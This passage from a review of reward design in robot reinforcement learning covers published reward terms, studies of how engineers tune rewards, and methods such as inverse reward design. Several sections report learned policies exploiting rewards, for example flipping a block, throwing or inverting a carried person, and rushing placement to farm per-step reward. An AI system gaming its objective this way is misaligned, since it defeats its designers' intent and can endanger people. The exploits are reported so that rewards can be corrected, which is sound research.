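The same term may appear in many published rewards because robots need it or because engineers start from each other's code. Bohlinger and Peters took their walking task from earlier work. They tested their value network and search method in detail, but not the individual reward terms. Xing and colleagues' quadruped needed only two terms once it had data from a conventional controller, which suggests that at least some long lists of terms are longer than necessary.

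*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs rewards and arrived at much the same list. It wrote itself guidelines for making a simulated Go2 walk, which recommend an exponential reward for matching the commanded speed, and penalties for tilting, for deviating from a body height of 0.32 metres and for abrupt actions. The language model behind the system was presumably trained on many published rewards, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The guidelines also forbid a torque penalty, but only because that simulation doesn't make torques available to the reward function. Terms may be missing from other published rewards for similar practical reasons.

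Some papers publish reward formulas without the weights. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated quadruped to walk, turn on the spot and hop by changing only the reward. Their formulas for turning and hopping contain eight coefficients without values, so the formulas alone don't determine what the robot will do. The code is public, and a reader can probably recover the values from it.

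### Picking up, placing and opening

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one block on another, a task that produced one of the best-known exploits in robot manipulation. In the usual account, one version of the reward increased with the height of the block's underside, and the arm turned the block over instead of lifting it. Turning it over raises the underside by the height of the block and doesn't require a secure grasp.

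A reward that measures several points on an object is harder to satisfy with the object in the wrong orientation. In *Local Policies Enable Zero-shot Long-horizon Manipulation*, Dalal, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained separate policies to pick up objects, place them, grasp handles, and open and close doors and drawers. Their placing reward compares eight points on the object with their positions when the object is resting stably. If a block were upside down, most of these points would be in the wrong place.

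The picking reward measures the gripper's distance to the nearest of many grasps sampled in advance, because the centre of an object is often a poor place to grip it. Penalties discourage the arm from pressing on things, twisting the gripper back and forth, or moving the object before grasping it.

The sign of a term can depend on the stage of the task. While the arm is reaching for a handle, it loses reward for moving the door. Once it holds the handle, it earns reward mainly for moving the door and loses reward for motions that would make the handle slip out. A single reward for the whole task would have to depend on which stage the arm had reached. Dalal and colleagues instead train each skill separately and use a vision-language model to choose the order. They then train camera-based policies to imitate the simulated ones. The complete system succeeded in 76% of trials on 50 real-world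 tasks.

### Carrying a person to a wheelchair

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (*Into My Arms*, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to carry a large ball to a box and a person from a bed to a wheelchair. They describe several exploits and how they changed the reward in response. Researchers choose which failures to disclose, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

The first exploit arose because the reward depended only on the object's distance to its destination. In the longer of the two wheelchair tasks, one of five training runs of a baseline robot produced a successful transfer. Of the robots from the other four runs, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, and one flipped the person through a full circle.

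Miller and colleagues' solution was to multiply the transport reward by

1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

where d is the largest distance between chosen points on the robot and the matching points on the person, and k sets how sharply the reward switches off. With d₀ at 0.3 metres, the robot gets half the transport reward at that distance and almost none once the person is well out of its arms.

The baseline also lacked two other parts of the method, so the wheelchair results don't isolate the effect of this gate. The ball task shows its effect separately, because the researchers added the parts one at a time. A robot rewarded for bringing its whole body close to the ball picked it up and threw it. With the gate added, the robot carried the ball, but the straight-line distance reward led it into the side of the box. The robot succeeded once another reward guided the ball along a path up and over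 the side.

A second exploit appeared during placement. The robot received a reward at every step for how precisely the object was positioned, so it rushed to the destination and positioned the object less precisely in order to collect the reward for more steps. For example, a robot that arrives with 50 steps left and holds a precision score of 0.6 would earn a total of 30, while one that takes 20 steps longer and reaches 0.8 would earn 24.

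Miller and colleagues switched to rewarding only the change in precision since the previous step. If both robots start near zero, the fast robot's total becomes 0.6 and the careful robot's 0.8, so the careful robot scores higher. Discounting still favours speed somewhat. At their discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 20 steps relative to the fast robot reduces the careful robot's 0.8 to about 0.65, and a delay of 29 steps, just under a second, would bring it below the fast robot's 0.6. Their published comparison doesn't test this change on its own.

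The third exploit involved the reset reward, which the robot earned for returning to its default posture after placing the object. The robot could collect this reward even if it pushed the object aside on the way. A second gate now switches the reward off when the object is away from its goal. The robot still earns the reward at every step, so it can collect more by finishing the placement early. This could bring back some of the haste that the change in the precision reward was meant to remove, although the object must at least be near the goal.

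One shortcut depended on the simulator as well as the reward. The simulated wheelchair couldn't move, so the robot learned to push hard against it while lowering the person. A real chair would have tipped over. The researchers made the simulated chair slightly larger than the real chair, which kept the physical robot from touching the real one.

The physical robot replayed recorded movements at a third of their original speed with a 15-kilogram mannequin. Some replays succeeded and others failed. The robot wasn't responding to the mannequin, and no person has taken part, so the trials don't show that the corrected reward is safe for patients.

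### Standing tall, hopping and shrinking

In *Hyperagents*, a simulated Go2 had to get its torso as high as possible. With a reward equal to torso height at each step, it always stood as tall as it could instead of jumping, and scored 0.348 on the test. The rewards written by Zhang and colleagues' program usually made the robot jump, and their median score was 0.372.

The reward in this case described the goal correctly, because it rewarded torso height, which was also the test measure, and jumping would have increased it. But the robot has to crouch before it can jump, which lowers the reward first, and the learning algorithm never got past that initial drop. The designer needed a different reward to help the robot learn, although the failure is easy to mistake for reward exploitation.

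Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' hopping reward avoids the problem by rewarding upward speed without penalising descent. Ten hops of 5 centimetres receive as much reward as one rise of 50 centimetres, while a robot that stands tall and still receives none. The same lack of a penalty for undoing progress led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to ride in circles, but here the designers wanted the repetition. Smaller penalties for drifting sideways and abrupt actions help keep the hopping in one place.

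Bohlinger and Peters found a different kind of exploit when they let a program redesign the robots' bodies. The program changed masses, dimensions, motor limits and other properties to increase the score predicted by a trained neural network. When nothing limited how far it could move from the original design, the predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. Starting from random variations of the Go2, the program lowered the average score by 19 points without a penalty for straying too far from the original, and raised it by 21 points with one.

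Even with that penalty, the program made many tall humanoids smaller, wider and more compact. Bohlinger and Peters think this improves stability and may also bring the robots closer to the typical humanoid in the training set. A buyer might want a tall robot to reach high shelves, but none of the 23 reward terms measures reach. Bohlinger and Peters note that designers can add terms to discourage unwanted body shapes, though the two didn't do so themselves.

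## Studies of how people design reward functions

Miller and colleagues described versions of their carrying reward that failed, but few papers report failed versions. Researchers who want to know how designers arrive at a reward therefore have to ask them or watch them work, and a few have done one or the other.

### What designers report

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly through correspondence with their authors. For eight papers, the authors explained how they had designed the reward. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem, including the discount factor, the conditions that end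 an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details for the other nine from their authors.

Trial and error is common outside driving too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and company research divisions. Half had most recently designed a reward for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined their reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, which may be one reason the same terms recur in published reward tables. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Only two had used their reward to score example runs, although this doesn't require training an agent and can expose serious faults.

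### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make on a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| What to look for | What they found in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Shaping terms with no guarantee that they are safe | Shaping in at least 13 of 19 papers |
| Runs that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
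| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Bad behaviour that the robot learns because it pays | One clear case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Outcomes that the reward leaves out | No count (passenger comfort is their example) |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count (collisions and repair costs are their example) |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 papers |
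| An incomplete description of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the task reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

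### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two runs that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. They could calculate the total reward for both runs in nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the run that crashed scored higher.

Designers can easily make the mistake of rewarding a crash more than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each 1% of a 10-kilometre route it completes and loses 20 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers the crashing car's score to −10, below the parked car's.

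The penalty is still far too small. A completed trip earns 100, which offsets ten crashes at −10 each. A car that crashes on ten trips out of eleven therefore has the same average score as one that stays parked, even though it has a collision every 6 kilometres. Since each kilometre earns 10 points, a designer who wants at least a million kilometres between collisions needs a penalty of 10 million.

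Knox and colleagues made this calculation for all nine rewards and compared the results with rough estimates of human crash rates. None of the rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

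In the example, a car that completes the trip safely scores highest under every penalty, so a good enough learner would drive safely rather than crash on purpose. The small penalty matters when the car can't yet complete the trip safely, because driving badly then scores higher than staying parked.

A designer may want a collision penalty that is too small early in training, since a car with a huge penalty could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Bohlinger and Peters phase in penalties for their walking robots in a similar way. But the final penalties in the driving papers were still too small by this test.

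### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues watched people design a reward for a much simpler task, *Hungry-Thirsty*. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous one. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

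The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task reward is 0 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it is not, regardless of thirst.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. They were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, though passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They each received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the others worked on a 4 × 4 grid.

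The reward had to work wherever the food and water were, but each training run used a single random placement. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has people design a separate reward for each environment. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid, so any failure at this stage was due to the reward, not the learning algorithm.

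When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) misstated the task. With a sample this small, the true share of similar people who would misstate it could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

A reward function can misstate the task by giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. One participant, P25, reasoned that having neither need was best, having both was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. P25 assigned −1 to having both needs, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to having neither. The ranking is sensible, but the agent can stay at the water, keep drinking, and collect 0.3 on most steps without ever eating.

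The table compares this with travelling between the food and the water, under the task reward and two participants' rewards on the 4 × 4 grid. The figures are approximate average rewards per step, calculated from the rules without discounting.

| Reward | Stay at the water | Eat, with food 3 steps away | Eat, with food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | **0.53** | **0.23** |
| P25 | 0.18 | **0.32** | −0.08 |
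| P23 | 0.45 | **0.62** | 0.39 |

Eating is best under all three rewards when the food is near the water, but when it is far away, the agents trained on both participants' rewards score higher by staying at the water and going hungry. A designer who trained the agent with food and water close together could watch it eat and not notice the flaw in the reward.

According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the participants ranked states by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. They consider this neglect of accumulated reward the main cause of the misstated tasks. One participant, P23, warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but P23's reward in the table, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), still includes one.

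Nobody needed to take this risk. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the task reward, but 97% of the participants used shaping anyway.

### Fitting a reward to one learner

A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly.

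To see how much a reward's success depends on the learner, the researchers tested 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards with a simple algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked them by how many steps the agent spent not hungry during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if every pair of rewards stays in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

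Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that about 53.5% of pairs kept their order, barely more than chance. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. A comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried gave a highest tau of 0.25, between PPO and A2C. The other five pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

Overfitting explains only part of this. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so a different ranking may be correct. Each score also averages only ten training runs, and chance differences between runs pull tau towards zero. Chance exaggerated the paper's most extreme example, in which one reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the difference was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

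In the appendix, the best of the 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5). In 1,000 further runs at each setting, it beat the reward that had come first at 0.8 and about matched the one that had come first at 0.5. This reward is the task reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. It lost to another reward at the higher learning rate, so the task reward isn't always the fastest to learn from, but it seems a good default for this task.

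Booth and colleagues counted a participant's submitted reward function as overfitted if another that the participant had tried and rejected did clearly better with DDQN, PPO or A2C. By this test, 15 of 22 participants had overfitted. For example, participant P20 rejected a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

This test is quite easy to fail. A rejected reward counted as "clearly better" if it gave a gain of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode, with even one of the three algorithms. When the researchers averaged over all three, the count fell to 11 of 24. They also replaced each participant's algorithm settings with standard ones, so they didn't check whether the submitted reward was better under the settings its designer had used to tune it. Some participants may simply have chosen a bad reward.

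Overfitting also makes published comparisons between algorithms less reliable. If researchers tune a reward using their own method and then test a rival method on it, the comparison favors their own method.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car uses one pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to many pairs and turn the result into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of runs, and the reward ranks the same runs by their totals. The score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, in a version that allows for ties:

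(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person.

In their driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The reward's ranking and the human ranking agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so a trivial disagreement would lower the score by the same amount.

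The score depends only on how the reward function ranks runs, so multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't affect it. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, if the runs in each pair start from the same state and continue indefinitely.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 self-described reinforcement learning practitioners. Each chose the better of two Hungry-Thirsty rewards four times in each of three conditions. All could see a ranking of 12 example runs, supposedly by an expert in the task.

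| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| The rewards and their alignment scores | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| The rewards, their scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude the initial work of ranking the runs.

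The test favoured the score in one respect, because the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure the researchers used to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would be less consistent and might omit something important.

In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward produced agents that averaged fewer than 2 of 200 steps without hunger. All 11 of these rewards gave a positive amount for being only hungry, and none of the alternatives did. Anyone who knew to avoid P25's mistake could have picked the better reward in those pairs by checking that value alone. Yet without the score, more than half of the participants did no better than chance.

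### Tuning eight weights from scratch

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The features measure changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, as well as engine use, crashes and safe landings.

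One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which were shown to the participants. After each adjustment, every participant saw the total reward for both clips in every pair, so they could check the order themselves. Six randomly chosen participants also saw the alignment score. Participants could not train a lander while tuning, but the researchers did so afterwards, with five training runs and 125 test landings for each person's final weights.

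| Group | Alignment score | Landings on the pad | Adjustments | Notable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 | Penalises engine use |
| Without score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 | Penalises engine use |
| Without score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 | Rewards crashing |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 | Rewards moving away from the pad |
| Without score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 | Very large weight on distance |
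| With score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 | Very large bonus for landing |
| With score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 | No penalty for engine use |
| With score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 | Rewards moving away from the pad |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 | Rewards only safe landing |
| With score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 | Uses all eight features |
| With score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 | Very large bonus for landing |

The average success rate was 63% with the score and 20% without it. Participants who saw the score also reported about 30% less workload. The difference in success rate is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-sided test, which assumes that the score can't do harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. With groups this small, one more success without the score would have changed the results considerably.

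The three people who rewarded crashing or moving away from the pad had the three lowest alignment scores. Two of Lee, Hong and Agrawal's graduate students made the same kind of mistake in their cabinet-opening rewards. An alignment score seems useful for catching such errors, although one of the three people with the lowest scores could see the score and submitted the weights anyway.

It is less useful for telling apart rewards without such obvious errors. One person's reward scored 0.68 and produced no successful landings, while another's scored 0.62 and landed successfully every time. Both people gave the same weights to distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, but the unsuccessful reward penalised tilting more heavily and subtracted 0.1 per step for each type of engine. At that rate, a lander that fires both for 100 steps loses 20 points, as much as the difference between a safe landing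 and a crash. That may be why the lander failed, but the researchers didn't test the weights separately.

### The case for trial and error

An engineer could reasonably argue that trial and error has produced working robots, and that this matters more than how students do on a grid task. People use the trained policy, not the reward, and a robot can behave well under a reward that would fail Knox and colleagues' checks. For example, Kim and colleagues' quadruped Raibo followed commands more accurately with a hand-tuned 12-term reward than with their limits.

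Repeated testing also catches mistakes. Seven of the 24 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they think trial and error is probably the reason. Participants in these studies had about an hour, and those who tuned the lander couldn't train it at all. The lander never landed, which an engineer with several months and a physical robot would probably have noticed.

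Still, testing only catches problems that occur in the tests. P23's agent looks fine until the food is far away, and a collision penalty that is a thousand times too small may look fine until the car faces a risk worth avoiding. The reply also barely addresses reusing a reward under new conditions. Raibo's 12-term reward worked poorly on a heavier robot, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to tune the reward. Working robots are also a selected sample, because engineers rarely publish projects they abandoned.

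None of these studies shows how often trial and error fails in professional robotics, because the participants were volunteers, many of them students, and the tasks were a grid and a simple simulated lander. It isn't clear whether professionals would fail more or less often. They have more experience and more time, but they have to balance far more than four numbers and usually have no exact measure of success to check their reward against.

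Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms that are separate from the task reward, and for correcting the task reward when a robot's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the task. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn it. For the onion robot, the first could depend only on where each onion ends up, while the second could include AvoidNoOp and PickAlreadyPlaced. The designers could then adjust the second as often as they liked and use the first to judge each version.

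## Tests of methods that correct or automate the designer's choices

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, but a person must still get both right. Several research groups have therefore tried to make robots depend less on what a designer writes, or to have software write the rewards instead.

### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write and test a reward with particular surroundings in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want there but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass, but it later encounters lava, which its designer hadn't considered.

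Inverse reward design estimates the weights that the designer really wants, w, from the weights that the designer wrote. The robot works out how it would behave in the training surroundings under the written reward and records the feature counts, φ̃. It then gives each candidate w the probability

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w. The product w·φ̃ is the score that w gives to the behaviour produced by the written reward, and β is how skilled the method assumes the designer to be. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a w that gives every behaviour a high score would look like a good explanation.

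The training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero under every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). Lava weights of −100 and +100 are each as probable as they were before the designer wrote anything.

If the onion robot's demonstrations contained no re-picks, that was at least weak evidence against re-picking, because the expert could have re-picked an onion. A map without lava gives no such evidence against driving into lava, because nobody could have done so there.

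A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still cross it. Suppose the short route crosses five squares of lava, a detour scores 2 points less before counting lava, and the robot considers lava weights of −1, 0 and 1. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled weights. The short route then loses 5 points to lava, so the detour scores 3 points higher.

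The same reasoning helps when two features always agree in training. In a second test, two sets of sensors report the terrain, and a reward that relies on either set produces the same behaviour. When lava then appears, one set registers it as the target and the other as grass. If the weights on the two target readings could be (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1), a real target scores 1 under all three, while lava scores as little as 0, so the cautious robot heads for the real target.

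In simulation, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of known terrain, none of them lava. The robot still tended to avoid lava, because weights that penalise lava's unusual measurements fit the training map as well as any others. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

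The researchers acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Worst-case planning also needs a baseline for comparing rewards. Without one, an action whose features are all zero scores 0 under every set of weights, and the robot prefers it to any action that scores below 0 under even one set. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best in preliminary tests, though the researchers expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

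No person wrote a reward for these experiments. In the simpler tests, the program picked the "designer's" weights at random. A real designer would still have to choose measurements whose weighted sum can express the true preference, set a range of plausible weights, and decide how cautious to be.

### One environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the same kind of inference to make the designer's job easier. The designer sets the weights separately for each environment, checking how the robot behaves there, and doesn't have to find weights that work everywhere. An algorithm then searches for weights under which all of these behaviours score well.

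This works better than averaging the weights. If a person sets a weight of −5 on closeness to a vase in one room and leaves it at 0 in a second room that has no vase, the average of −2.5 may let the arm pass too close to the vase. The algorithm uses only how each setting makes the arm move. The vase weight can't affect movement in the second room, so the 0 has no effect.

In the main test, 60 people recruited online used sliders to set four reward weights for a simulated Jaco arm, which has seven joints. The weights applied to the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table. Each participant designed rewards both for one environment at a time and for all of them at once. Another 30 people did the same for a robot crossing a grid of coloured terrain. Averaged over the two studies, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6%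 higher for ease of use. It also lowered *regret*, the true reward that a robot loses by planning with the designed reward, by 69.8% in new environments.

Some of that improvement could have come from the inference rather than from designing a reward separately for each environment. To check, the researchers also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret on the grid, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

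In further grid tests with five kinds of terrain, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. It helped less when every environment contained all five, because people faced the whole problem each time, and when each contained only two, because the trade-off was easy either way. Separate design saved a statistically significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

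Participants had an easier job than a real designer in one respect, because they were shown the path the robot should take and didn't have to decide it themselves. They adjusted the sliders until the robot took that path. Someone also has to choose the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe the usual practice as a cycle in which the designer picks a reward, eventually meets an unusual environment where it encourages the wrong behaviour, revises it and repeats. They argue that robotics should treat this cycle as part of the problem instead of pretending, as researchers usually do, that the reward is exact and final.

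### Noticing that a feature is missing

A person can often correct a robot by pushing its arm. Suppose the robot's features are cup tilt and height above the table, and someone pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. Neither feature changes, so the new path scores the same as the old one under every possible weighting, and no weighting can explain the correction.

Bobu and colleagues turned this into a test, which they used in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). The robot compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount. For the sideways push, that minimum is zero. A large gap suggests that the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure, so the robot shouldn't adjust its existing weights much. A clumsy push can also produce a large gap, so a single correction isn't conclusive.

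The robot can then ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature's value is high, such as directly over the laptop, to one where it is low. After several of these demonstrations, a neural network learns a function whose value falls steadily along each one. The robot adds this function to its list of features and fits the weights again. The person no longer has to write a formula, but has to understand what is missing well enough to demonstrate it.

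Sometimes the designer has included the feature, but it matters only in some circumstances. Distance from a stove, for example, is important only when the stove is hot. A weighted sum of distance and heat can't express this, because moving 10 centimetres further away adds the same amount to the sum at every temperature.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, learn a version of each feature that depends on the rest of the state. They show a person two situations and ask in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference, which is the right answer if the stove is off in both. A neural network learns this version of the feature from the answers. The robot then learns each feature's weight from ordinary questions about which situation the person prefers overall.

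In simulations with a Jaco arm carrying a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts leave out the 100 or 300 earlier questions that every method received. The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat, because the simulated person's true reward was a weighted sum of adjusted features, the form that the method assumes. When only one feature depended on context, the method also started with that feature identified and used all its early questions on it.

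The learned features were meant to capture that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, but in some simulations it still had an effect. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing questions at random, which left parts of the range uncovered.

They also asked 12 people to teach the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. Participants rated the adjusted features above the original ones after only 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off after about 50. They judged the features on a screen, not by watching an arm move. For distance from a person, six of the 12 wanted roughly the same relationship and the other six wanted five different ones, so one fixed formula would have disappointed many of them.

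### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Demonstrations can also leave a feature's importance unclear. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may care but be busy keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature a weight θ and a level of attention β. The probability of a demonstration depends only on the product βθ. If that product is close to zero, the demonstrations can't show whether the person lacked the preference or the attention.

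The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so for each feature it first simulates robots that try to control the feature and robots that ignore it, and compares the person's demonstrations with both. It then calculates which set of features the person most probably neglected. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature and reaches 1,024 for ten, so a language model judges which features are likely to matter for the task.

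The robot then names the doubtful features in a template sentence, for example saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it treats the old demonstrations as weak evidence about those features and the new ones as strong evidence. In simulation, asking targeted questions recovered the true reward better than asking random ones or collecting more data. In a study with a physical Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot move.

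This test would probably miss the onion robot's problem. Competent sorters never re-pick an onion, so PickAlreadyPlaced is zero in every demonstration. The method takes low variation as a sign that a person was controlling the feature carefully, so the robot would not ask about it. Even if it did, more demonstrations of good sorting would contain no re-picks either. Asking directly how bad a re-pick is would help more.

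### From objectives to features to weights

Merker and colleagues assume that someone has already drawn up a list of candidate features. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for making the list. The designer writes down every objective that comes to mind and asks why each one matters until they reach an objective that matters for its own sake. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

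A designer who asked these questions about the onion robot would probably remove re-picking and idling from the task reward, because they matter only because they waste time, which reduces the number of onions the robot sorts.

The second step uses a causal diagram to find the set of variables with the lowest total measurement cost. A variable is covered if the designer measures it or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose the designer needs to cover trip time and fuel use, which are both determined by distance and speed. If measuring time costs 3, fuel 4, and distance and speed 1 each, the algorithm selects distance and speed, for a total of 2. Shi and Knox prove that a standard method for finding the maximum flow through a network always finds the lowest-cost set.

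However, the cheapest set may not suit a linear reward. Two trips, 30 kilometres at 30 km/h and 60 kilometres at 60 km/h, take a total of 120 minutes. Swapping the speeds gives trips of 30 and 120 minutes, or 150 in total. Any weighted sum of distance and speed gives both pairs the same total, so no weights can make the sum reproduce trip time. The designer could add distance divided by speed as a feature, but that feature is trip time itself.

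In the last step, a person answers questions about pairs of imaginary outcomes, and each answer rules out some possible values for the weights. Asking these questions doesn't require training a robot. Suppose a blemished onion in the bin is worth 1 and the designer knows only that the penalty for a good onion, c, is between 0 and 1. The person could first choose between a bin with 9 blemished and 4 good onions and a bin with 7 blemished and no good ones. The choice shows whether c is below or above 0.5. If each question halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it to less than 0.001. The number of questions grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of weights.

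Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers can never contradict one another, because every question divides the weights that are still possible. For the same reason, a mistake never shows up as a contradiction. If c is really 0.45 and the person gets the first question wrong, the algorithm discards everything below 0.5, and correct answers to all the later questions can only bring the estimate down to 0.5. A practical version would need to repeat some questions or allow for errors. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often people make such mistakes, or whether two designers who ask themselves "why?" arrive at the same objectives.

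### Language models as reward designers

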